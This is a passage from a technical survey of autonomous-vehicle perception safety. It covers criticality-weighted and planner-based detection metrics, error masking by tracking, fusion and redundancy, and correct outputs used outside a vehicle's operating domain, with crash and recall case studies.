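Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a graded score instead. Each object has a criticality *c* between 0 and 1, based mainly on how soon a collision or near miss could occur. Multiplying *c* by the severity of the possible collision gives a weight *w*. The object score is

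*S*_obj = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + Σ *wᵢ*) / (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + Σ *cᵢ*),

where objects 0 and 1 are the two worst cases and the sums cover the rest. Suppose there are three fully critical objects and the detector misses one, with a severity of 0.9. If the detected objects add nothing to the top line, the score is 0.31. A plain average would give 0.70, so two good detections do much less to hide one dangerous miss.

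The researchers tested the metric on 159 simulated accident scenarios, with 4,995 frames, from the DeepAccident data set. In one scenario, the detector keeps missing a car that is about to hit the automated vehicle from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1, a standard measure that combines missed and phantom objects, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The researchers generated the errors with statistical sensor models they controlled, so the results show how the metric behaves but not how safe any real detector is.

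Kaul and colleagues, whose braking measure for missed objects appeared earlier, score phantom objects by

false speed reduction = duration × average braking required.

On nuScenes, a phantom that lasted 12 seconds and called for mild braking of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s. Another that called for 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s. The recorded car never slows down in response to a phantom, so the braking called for keeps accumulating, and the scores are not literal losses of speed.

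For missed objects, Kaul and colleagues record only the highest braking demand. A one-frame miss and a miss of several seconds can therefore get the same score, although the braking example shows that the one-frame miss may be harmless. They also calculate the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear:

*a* = 2Δ*y* / *T*²,

where Δ*y* is the sideways distance the car has to move and *T* is the time available. One detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking would have taken the maximum of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would also have worked, provided the next lane was free.

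### Training a detector on a safety-weighted score

Liao and colleagues are the only ones of these four groups to test whether training on such a score reduces collisions. Their evaluation score, which correlated strongly with simulated crashes, averages the standard nuScenes detection score with a measure they call USC:

USC = coverage × distance ratio.

Coverage is the share of the object's outline that the predicted box encloses. The distance ratio falls below 1 if the box places the object's near side too far away, but it stays at 1 if the box places that side too close.

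This measure stops distinguishing between boxes once they are safe enough, so Liao and colleagues trained with a smoother one, EC-IoU. It resembles the usual measure of overlap between the predicted and true boxes, but gives each point in the true box a weight of

(*r*_centre / *r*)^*α*,

where *r* is the distance from the car to the point and *r*_centre is the distance to the centre of the true box. For a truck centred 10 metres away, with *α* = 4, a point at 8 metres has a weight of 2.4 and a point at 12 metres has a weight of 0.5. Training therefore pulls predicted boxes toward the car.

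They added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that also produces detections. On nuScenes, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.086 per cent with *α* = 2, and to 0.078 per cent with *α* = 4, a reduction of about 30 per cent. The standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the model with more collisions.

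Each figure is an average over ten training runs, which matters because collisions are rare in this test. However, the test compares planned paths with recorded traffic, in which other drivers cannot react to the car. The result is good evidence that the change improves planning in such recordings, but it does not show that crashes on the road would fall by 30 per cent.

### Can one object be scored at a time?

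All four metrics calculate danger separately for each object and then combine the results, but a planner does not always treat objects separately. Suppose two pedestrians are standing side by side in the road. If the detector misses one, the car still brakes for the other. A score based on how hard the car would have to brake for the missed pedestrian rates the miss as critical, even though it has no effect on the car's behaviour.

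One could instead remove each pedestrian from the true scene in turn and check whether the car would act differently. If either of two pedestrians would make the car brake, removing just one changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant, yet the car would drive on if the detector missed both. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with two objects that each justify hard braking.

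A better test is to start with the objects the detector reported and add the missed ones back one at a time. If it missed one of the two pedestrians, adding that person makes no difference, so the error is harmless. If it missed both, adding either makes the car brake. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that this kind of test is sufficient for two types of planner. For these planners, if no single added object changes the action, adding all of them will not either. In one type, such as an emergency braking controller, the object that requires the hardest braking determines the action. The other type chooses from a fixed set of paths, and only the worst object on each path lowers its rating.

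The proof does not extend to planners that add up risks. For example, if a planner slows down when the total risk exceeds 5, two missed cyclists with a risk of 3 each would be irrelevant separately but not together. Later work on hazardous combinations searches for such cases directly.

Pham Cong and colleagues use the test to save computing power. Their system processes the scene at low resolution and places hypothetical objects in it. It then processes at high resolution only the places where an object would change the car's action and the detections that the current action depends on. On three driving data sets, it produced the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution in 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. The main experiments used a braking controller of the type covered by the proof, so the high agreement is little evidence of how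 the method would perform with planners that add up risks. Matching the high-resolution result also does not guarantee a safe action, because the high-resolution detector can be wrong.

How dangerous it is to miss an object can also depend on a different kind of output. Gamerdinger and colleagues adjust their score for errors in lane detection. Missing a car in the next lane matters little if the automated vehicle detects its own lane correctly. If its estimate of that lane wrongly includes the missed car's position, the score falls.

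### Scoring the whole scene with a planner

Planner-based metrics avoid these problems by passing all the detected objects to a planner at once. Philion and colleagues introduced the best-known one, planning KL-divergence (PKL), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Given a set of objects, it predicts the probability that the car will be at each position over the next few seconds. The metric compares the predictions for the true objects with those for the detected ones:

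PKL = Σ *D*_KL(*p*(position | true objects) ‖ *p*(position | detected objects)),

summed over the future time steps. *D*_KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 if they are identical. Missing one of two pedestrians should barely change the prediction, while missing both should change it a lot.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with average precision for three detectors on nuScenes. The two measures ranked the detectors in the same order overall but differed in dense traffic, at junctions, at high speed, and in rain or darkness. One detector's average precision was 0.49 when the car was standing still and 0.51 when it was creeping forward, but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. This makes sense because a stationary car has fewer decisions to get wrong. The comparison also showed that the planner, which has no route to follow, may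 be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction, so some of the score then reflects the planner's own uncertainty.

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) combines the two approaches by rating the importance of individual objects and using PKL to check the effect on the planned trajectory.

However, a larger change in the car's plan is not always more dangerous. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a misplaced traffic cone. One error makes the car waste time on a long detour around a cone that isn't there. Another makes it swerve slightly and hit the real cone. PKL would be higher for the harmless detour.

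Li and Yang therefore measure how an error changes the planner's reasons for choosing one action over another. They assume a planner that picks the action with the highest expected utility, and calculate its preference for action *a* over action *b* as

*ξ* = E[*U*(*a*)] − E[*U*(*b*)],

where *U* is the utility of each action and E is the average over the possible states of the world. In their worked example, a car 2 metres wide is driving down the middle of a road 6 metres wide. Driving on costs 10 if there is a cone in its path and nothing otherwise, while an emergency stop always costs 5. The real cone is at the left edge of the road, so the planner should prefer driving on by 5 points. The detector places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, in the car's path. The preference becomes −5, and the car stops for no reason.

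If the detector had instead placed the cone at the right edge, 5 metres from its true position, the preference would not have changed. Li and Yang call the part of an error that changes the preference planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant. By their measure, a third of the error in the needless-stop case is planning-critical. They criticise metrics that weight errors only by distance from the car, because these can give an object behind the car the same weight as one in front.

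Planner-based scores can rate the same detector error as critical for one car and irrelevant for another, because the cars use different planners. This makes the scores less useful for comparing detectors in general, but an engineer assessing a particular car needs the score for that car's planner. Li and Yang's method also requires a planner with an explicit utility function, and its results depend on how well the penalties in that function are set. If the designers set the penalty for hitting a cone too low, an error that leads to hitting one will look minor.

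Li and Yang's score and PKL also evaluate the plan at a single moment. A detector that loses the stopped vehicle for one frame may drastically change the plan for that frame and get a bad score, even though the car in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example would recover by braking slightly harder. To find out whether the error is hazardous, an engineer has to follow it through later frames.

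## Errors masked by tracking, fusion and redundancy

Masking occurs when later processing removes or weakens an output error so that it does not change the system's behaviour. Automated cars mask many errors this way. The correction can come from other frames, other sensors or a separate program. Masking works well only if these sources are wrong at different times, so it fails for common-cause errors, which share one cause and occur together.

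### How a tracker bridges missed frames

A tracker keeps a list of objects and estimates the position and speed of each. With every new frame, it predicts where each object should be, matches the new detections to these predictions and updates its estimates. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), when an object has no matching detection, the tracker should move it along its predicted path, widen the uncertainty around its position and lower its survival score. Engineers call this coasting. If the detector finds the object again within a set time, the planner receives an unbroken record of it. Otherwise, the tracker deletes the object from its list.

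Trackers commonly confirm a new object only after *M* detections in the last *N* frames, so a false detection that lasts one frame never reaches the planner. AB3DMOT, introduced in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), uses a stricter version that requires a match in several frames in a row.

The same rule delays the confirmation of real objects. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a vehicle only after half a second and at least five detections. A car at 20 m/s covers 10 metres in that time. If the car first detects a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead and reacts after 0.3 seconds, it must brake at 5.9 m/s² to stop in time, by the braking formula used earlier. Waiting another half second for confirmation raises this to 8.3 m/s², close to the physical limit.

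*Smart Surveillance* (2024) measured the benefit of coasting on video of people. Randomly deleting 30 per cent of the detections cut a standard tracking score from 69.2 to 48.3 without coasting. With up to three frames of coasting, the score was 65.7. Coasting also produced more false positives, because the tracker kept people who had left. On the original detections, three frames of coasting raised false positives from 53 to 130, and ten frames raised them to 302.

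Random deletions are the easiest kind to bridge, because real misses tend to come in runs. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI in which a lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames. Suppose that the estimated probability of the car's existence was 0.999 before the gap, and that the detector misses 5 per cent of frames independently. The tracker then calculates

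P(car exists) = 0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11,

and may drop a car that is still there. If the tracker instead assumes that misses tend to persist, three in a row are weaker evidence that the car has gone, and the probability is 0.875. This change improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tried.

Persistent phantoms pass the confirmation rule in the same way. Kaul and colleagues show AB3DMOT tracking a phantom vehicle for 19 seconds. A tracker can also lose its record of an object that the sensors still detect. This happened before the Tempe crash, when the software discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object.

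### A stop sign in 95 per cent of frames

The British standards body BSI has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 that relies on this kind of masking. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives requirements for a camera-based stop sign detector. Hawkins divides the number of signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles by the number it is expected to encounter over that distance, which gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign.

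The camera captures each sign in many frames, and the decision component can wait for more evidence before it acts. So the system architect specifies how many detections the component needs per sign. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance from the sign at which it needs them. The detector must therefore correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. It must also avoid false detections in more than 99 per cent of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

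Hawkins does not give the arithmetic that leads to 95 per cent. An illustration with invented figures shows how much depends on the pattern of misses. Suppose the decision component looks at five frames and needs three detections. It loses the sign if the detector misses three or more frames. If each miss is independent and has a probability of 0.05,

P(lost) = Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(5 − *i*), summed from *i* = 3 to 5, ≈ 0.0012.

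Now suppose that in 0.5 per cent of encounters low sun makes the detector miss all five frames. To keep the overall miss rate at 5 per cent, the rate in the other encounters has to be about 4.5 per cent. Then

P(lost) ≈ 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00086 ≈ 0.0059.

| Pattern of misses | Frames missed | Signs lost |
|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent. | 5% | 0.12% |
| 0.5% of signs are missed in all five frames, and the other misses are independent. | 5% | 0.59% |
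| 5% of signs are missed in all five frames, and no other frames are missed. | 5% | 5% |

If engineers check the requirement as an average over all frames, the three detectors pass equally. Looking at more frames does not solve the problem. If the rule were six detections in eleven frames, independent misses would make the system miss only about six signs in a million, but low sun that spoiled all eleven frames would still make it miss 0.5 per cent of signs.

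*The missing link* addresses this by requiring a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence using single-frame error rates. The formula can differ between conditions. For example, the sum above might give a valid bound on overcast days but not in low sun.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score pools detections from many images, so it cannot show whether the model missed one sign repeatedly or many different signs. To find out, testers would need sequences of frames, as they would for Pai's "No Entry" signs.

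The voting rule also masks false detections. If these were independent and occurred at the permitted rate of 1 per cent per frame, they would produce a phantom stop sign in about one in 100,000 groups of five frames. But they may not be independent. Hawkins lists an advertising board as a possible cause, and a board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

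### Sensor fusion

Fusion software converts readings from different sensors to the same time and coordinates, works out which readings belong to the same object, and combines them. A standard way to combine two distances is to give more weight to the less uncertain one:

fused distance = (*d*₁/*σ*₁² + *d*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²),

where *d* is each sensor's estimate and *σ* its standard deviation. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 30 metres, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the lidar puts it at 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fused distance is 39.8 metres. If the obstacle really is 40 metres away, fusion has masked nearly all of the camera's error. If it is 30 metres away and a bump has tilted the lidar, fusion has thrown out the correct reading. The result is the same in both cases, because the weights depend on each sensor's assumed uncertainty and nobody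 has told the software about the bump.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, observed both outcomes in Baidu's Apollo. They injected sensor faults in simulation and ran 100 scenarios for each fault. They counted a violation if the car collided, obstructed others, broke a speed limit, ran a red light or failed to reach its destination, but only if it did none of these without the fault.

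| Injected fault | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Shift in the camera's colour balance | 9.4 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Strong light on the lidar | 65.7 |
| Lidar tilted | 95 |

These figures come from a search for the most harmful version of each fault, so they do not estimate how often such faults cause trouble on the road. Still, Apollo tolerated a tilted camera, while a working camera could not compensate for a tilted lidar, because Apollo relies mainly on lidar to avoid obstacles. Some of the apparent masking of camera faults may only reflect how little Apollo uses the camera for this task.

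The colour fault was harmful because lidar cannot tell a red light from a green one. A reddish tint made Apollo stop at green lights, and a yellowish tint made it classify yellow lights as green. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Viana et al., 2026) calls this "incomplete multisensor redundancy", a term from earlier work. Each sensor preserves a different part of the information the car needs, so a car with three sensors may have only one source for a particular fact.

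Sensors can also fail together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argued that engineers can treat errors in different sensors as approximately independent. Even in fog, which affects both, a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that are not there. That is plausible for fog, but the errors are not independent in every condition. When Tian and colleagues simulated a high beam shining on the car, the light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar, so both lost the same part of the scene. This sharply increased the number of violations.

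Fusion software that tends to reject objects supported by only one sensor will report fewer phantoms but may miss more real objects. Kaul and colleagues' results on nuScenes fit this pattern. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and camera, reported 3,440 phantom cars, less than a tenth as many as either of two lidar-only systems. But it missed 3,865 real cars, compared with 3,252 and 3,554 for the lidar-only systems. Fusion may not be the only reason, because the three systems use different detectors and the study's single confidence threshold suits some better than others.

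### Separately trained networks

Redundancy can also come from running several models on the same task and combining their answers. In Fu and colleagues' simulated crossroads, one driving system detected a cyclist in time and another did not, which suggests that two different systems could compensate for each other's errors.

How far they can do so depends on the correlation between their errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that for two networks with the same small error rate *p*,

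P(both wrong) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²,

where *ρ* is the correlation. If *p* is one in 10,000 and the errors are independent, both networks are wrong once in 100 million inputs. A correlation of only 0.01 makes this about once in a million.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations. Two networks trained on the same data had error correlations of about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for CIFAR-10. Giving them separate training data lowered these figures to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. For the one-eighth of images on which the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1. A check that accepts an output when two confident networks agree would therefore miss almost all the errors in that group. Some of those errors may be due to incorrect labels, which would make both networks appear wrong at once.

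These experiments used simple networks and small images. Nagao and Machida (2026) tested larger detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They counted the errors that every detector shared, which no voting rule can correct, and scored three voting rules by mean average precision. The rules keep a detection if any, at least half, or all of the detectors report it.

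| Detectors | Errors shared by all | Any | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Redundancy removed errors, but far fewer than it would have if the detectors' errors were independent. If five detectors each erred independently on 19.4 per cent of objects, all five would err together on only about 0.03 per cent. Redundancy helped least between detectors of similar design. YOLOv8n shared 15.6 per cent of errors with its relative YOLOv5n, but 7.8 per cent with the differently built FCOS.

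A vote can also discard a correct answer. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588, and the group of five did worse under every rule, although for more than 95 per cent of objects at least one of the five was right. The same happened with language models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

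Voting can still be worthwhile when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, all written by AI agents, on a million inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, the average for a vote of three would have been below one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) expresses this as redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivers. In the stop-sign illustration with low sun, the effectiveness is

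(5 − 0.59) / (5 − 0.12) ≈ 0.90.

The car loses five times as many signs as it would if misses were independent, despite a seemingly good score of 0.90. For a safety argument, the number of signs lost is more useful than the score.

### Monitors that override an output

Smith and colleagues suggested runtime monitors for unexpected outputs. A monitor can mask an error by replacing the output, switching to another channel or slowing the car. In Hawkins's example, software can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the detector, which can put the car into a safe state.

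Monitors are usually simpler than the software they check, which makes them easier to verify but limits which errors they can detect. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) acknowledges that such a monitor can detect only some of the main channel's errors.

A more sensitive monitor overrides more correct outputs. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that examines the internal activity of a 3D object detector over several frames. Its false-alarm rate was 24 per cent when it was set to catch half of the errors, 64 per cent when set to catch 90 per cent, and 76 per cent when set to catch 95 per cent. If every alarm made the car brake, the monitor would replace missed objects with many needless stops. A milder response, such as increasing the following distance, would make false alarms less disruptive but would mask fewer of the detector's errors.

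### What field data leave out

Masking can conceal a weakness for a long time. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues observe in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that fusion methods compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor it is. A car like the one in Tian's tests could drive for months with a tilted camera and give its operator no reason to inspect it. The fault would matter once the lidar also deteriorated. Safety drivers can also conceal weaknesses when they correct a car's mistakes without reporting them.

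Logging the masked errors does not always help. In the stop-sign illustration, an operator might record every sign that the car detected in only three of five frames, and treat these as near misses. They make up 2.1 per cent of encounters when the detector's misses are independent, but only 1.8 per cent in the version with low sun, even though the detector is more dangerous there. Signs missed in all five frames are not logged, so the operator needs another source, such as a map of stop signs, to find them.

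Counting only crashes can also miss errors that reduce a safety margin. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, and added false perceptions in about half of them. Missed detections, phantom objects and delays significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift did not significantly raise those odds, but it significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle. Anyone who counted only collisions could therefore mistake it for a masked error.

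### Should a masked error count as a hazard contribution?

The argument against counting a masked error is that nothing hazardous followed, so Burton's causal chain would contain no safety-related failure. Counting every masked error would also overwhelm the analysis, since Kaul and colleagues found that most perception errors fall below their thresholds for criticality. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) therefore counts an error as safety-relevant only if it persists in at least 10 of 15 frames, a window of half a second. This filter is sensible if the tracker in the actual car can bridge shorter gaps.

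That condition is also the main argument for keeping masked errors in the record, because masking depends on the surrounding system, which can change. If engineers shorten the tracker's memory to get rid of phantoms, misses that used to be harmless will reach the planner, even though the detector has not changed. Engineers who had dropped those misses from the record would have no warning. ISO 21448 has a category for weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination, and engineers cannot look for such combinations if they have deleted the masked errors.

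*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes the most cautious position, treating even a single miss in the critical region as hazardous. In its example, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Treating one miss as hazardous makes sense for a monitor that has to react early, but as a classification it puts one missed frame in the same category as the fourteen that lead to a crash.

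It is better to classify the event by its result and record the masked error separately, along with what masked it and the conditions under which the masking would stop.

| Error | What masks it | When the masking stops |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a stop sign in two of five frames. | The three-in-five rule | The detector misses one more frame. |
| A bump tilts the camera. | The lidar | The same bump tilts the lidar. |
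| A colour shift makes a yellow light look green. | Nothing in Apollo's camera and lidar | It never starts. |

The last column shows which errors need attention first. The two missed frames are minor if misses are independent but serious if they cluster, so the entry is of little use until someone measures the correlation between misses.

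## Correct outputs used in the wrong conditions

Tracking, fusion and voting compare outputs with one another to mask errors, so they offer little protection when every output is correct. At the junction where the robotaxi hit the fire truck, a second camera would also have detected a green light.

An output belongs in this category if it matches its reference value and the hazard comes from the conditions in which the system uses it. In symbols,

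*y* = *r*(*x*), *H*(*y*, *c*₁) = 0 and *H*(*y*, *c*₂) = 1,

where *x* is the input, *y* the output and *r*(*x*) the reference value. *H* is 1 if acting on the output in conditions *c* leads to a hazard, and 0 if not. For the green light, *c*₁ is a clear junction and *c*₂ is one with a fire truck crossing. A simple test is to imagine a perfect component doing the same task. If the hazard would remain, improving the model will not remove it.

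The conditions can be wrong in four ways, which call for different repairs.

| Case | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The system is outside its operational design domain (ODD). | A lane-keeping function measures the lane correctly on a road where trucks cross. | Where the car may use the function |
| The output is true but irrelevant. | A sign reader correctly reads a stop sign that applies only to the exit lane. | How the system decides which signs apply |
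| The output is out of date. | A map gives the speed limit from before the roadworks. | How long the system relies on the output |
| Engineers reuse the component in a system with other needs. | A stop sign detector built for a car goes into a truck. | The component's requirements |

Hawkins warns that a car may brake abruptly for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving the motorway, if the detector puts the sign in the wrong place. Misplacing the sign would be an output error. If the planner brakes even though the detector placed the sign properly, the output is correct but irrelevant, and the weakness is in the software that matches signs to lanes.

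How quickly an output goes out of date depends on what it describes. Hawkins's detector must place a stop sign to within 1.2 metres. A car at 20 m/s travels that far in 0.06 seconds, so the sign's position relative to the car goes out of date almost immediately unless later software corrects for the car's movement. A posted speed limit may stay the same for years and then change overnight. Either output can be correct when the input is recorded but wrong when the output is used, so an analyst has to state which time the reference value is for. An output counts as correct but out of date only if the reference value is for the time of recording.

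Reusing a component in a different vehicle is risky because its requirements contain assumptions about the original one. Hawkins's 80-metre requirement for stop signs fits only a car like the one Hawkins assumed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car and a truck both travel at 20 m/s and react after 0.3 seconds. By the braking formula used earlier, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and needs about 73 metres to stop, while the truck brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 106. If the detector first reports a sign at 80 metres, its output is correct, but the truck stops 26 metres past the sign.

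### A stop sign on an advertisement

Some outputs are correct for one task and wrong for another that sounds much the same.

| What the camera sees | Task: find the pattern | Task: find real road signs | Task: find the rules that apply to the car now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign printed on an advertisement | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| A stop sign for the exit lane only | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
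| A 55 mph sign that roadworks have suspended | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

Labelling the advertisement "stop sign" is best treated as an output error, as it is in Hawkins. A car has to detect real stop signs, not pictures of them, and an image usually shows enough of the surroundings to distinguish a billboard from a sign.

The other two rows are harder. Hawkins words the requirements in terms of signs on the car's planned path, which comes close to the task in the last column. But the detector in that example receives only camera frames. Two cars could record the same image while one stays on the motorway and the other leaves it, and the right answer would differ. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* found the same problem with industrial commands, and retraining cannot solve it. It is more reasonable to require the detector to find real road signs, count both outputs as correct,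 and make the rest of the system responsible for deciding whether the signs apply. The old lane marking in Smith and colleagues' example can be treated the same way if the task is to find painted lines.

However, that is a design choice. If engineers gave the detector the planned route and a current list of roadworks, they could reasonably assign it the task in the last column, and the same outputs would then be errors. If they wanted the detector to identify the rules in force but specified only that it identify signs, the gap would be an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448.

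### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck turning left across its path near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h), with Tesla's Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver died. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

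Tesla's manual reserved the steering function for highways that traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. The road near Williston, US-27A, has junctions where vehicles turn across the oncoming lanes. Autopilot checked the type of road using satellite positioning, map data and speed signs, but its categories differed from the manual's. It classed US-27A, which has a median, as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. Earlier in the trip the car had used State Road 24, which has no median and which the software classed as "non-preferred", but this only limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit.

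The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as probable causes. It found that Autopilot's design contributed, partly by letting the driver use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

The investigation did not show that Autopilot's outputs were correct. The car's records contain no sign that the system detected the truck, and it did not brake or give a warning. An output of "no vehicle ahead" would have been wrong about the actual scene, but it may not have been a failure under the specification, because Tesla had designed the system to respond to vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane and not to crossing traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its own inquiry, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), in January 2017. According to NTSB, NHTSA found no defect, and none of the manufacturers it surveyed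 had designed their emergency braking to handle crossing traffic up to model year 2016.

The steering angle hardly changed before the impact, which suggests that the car was following its lane, but the investigators did not report checking the car's lane estimates against measurements. Williston therefore clearly involved use outside the ODD, but it is uncertain whether the output was correct.

### A work zone inside the permitted area

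Ford limits hands-free use of its BlueCruise system to mapped stretches of limited-access highway, the sort of restriction NTSB recommended after Williston. On 3 March 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes the crash mainly to the Ford driver's impairment and distraction.

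Ford permitted BlueCruise on the road, but the crash happened in a long-term work zone where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph and the lanes had narrowed from 12 to 11 feet. BlueCruise does not switch off simply because it is in a work zone, and the 11-foot lanes were still wide enough for it to operate. The NTSB listed hands-free operation in work zones with reduced speed limits among the system's deficiencies.

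The car's map still showed the 55 mph limit that applied before the roadworks. Whether this affected the crash depends on the camera's reading of the speed limit, which the car did not record. An optional function keeps the car no more than 20 mph above the speed limit it detects, and gives the camera's reading priority over the map's. If the camera had read the 45 mph signs, the function would have capped the speed at 65 mph. The car was travelling at 72 mph, so NTSB inferred that the function was off. But if the function had used the map's limit, the cap would have been 75 mph, and the car could have been travelling at 72 mph with the function on. The inference therefore assumes that the camera had read the signs. That is likely, since NTSB describes them as clearly visible, but no data confirm it.

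A second camera, which tracked the driver's gaze, gives better evidence of a true but irrelevant output. For the last five seconds before the crash, it recorded a gaze toward the road. A still image shows the driver holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position with a phone, and every time that driver looked at the phone, the system reported "Front Windshield". This direction was correct, but it could not show that the driver was watching the road. In the crash, the system had also recorded with high confidence that the driver was attentive, which was probably an error.

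The NTSB investigated a similar crash in San Antonio, Texas, where another Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because false detections at high speed would cause sudden, needless braking. The cruise control would therefore not have braked even if the sensors had correctly detected the stationary car, although the separate emergency braking system could have. Nobody knows whether the sensors detected the car, because the module that should have stored the data did not record the crash.

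### Floods and traffic cones

A clear recent case of a correct output with a hazardous result comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), so the detection was right, though the evidence that the car made it is Waymo's own account. The fault was in what the car did next, so a better water detector would not have helped.

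Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, narrowed their approved operating conditions. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. These limits would have excluded the flooded road, which was within the approved conditions that morning.

A second recall is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that Waymo says they did not recognize, which suggests wrong outputs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes this to wrongly prioritizing other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. The output was wrong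 if a car did not recognize the zone, but if it recognized the zone and entered to avoid another hazard, the fault was in the planner's priorities and the output was correct. The new software addresses both possibilities, so the repair does not show which one occurred.

Working sensors also don't guarantee a correct output. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* includes Waymo's assurance that the sensors "remained fully functional" during these events, but that doesn't establish whether the software recognized the buses and their signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes a later incident in Austin, in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals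 were active. The assistant answered "No" although the lights were flashing, and the car drove on. The car acted on a false answer, so the incident falls outside this category.

### Detecting that a car has left its ODD

To enforce an ODD, engineers write it as a list of conditions, each with a permitted range. The car estimates the conditions as it drives, and the check passes if

*ĉᵢ* is in *Dᵢ* for every *i*,

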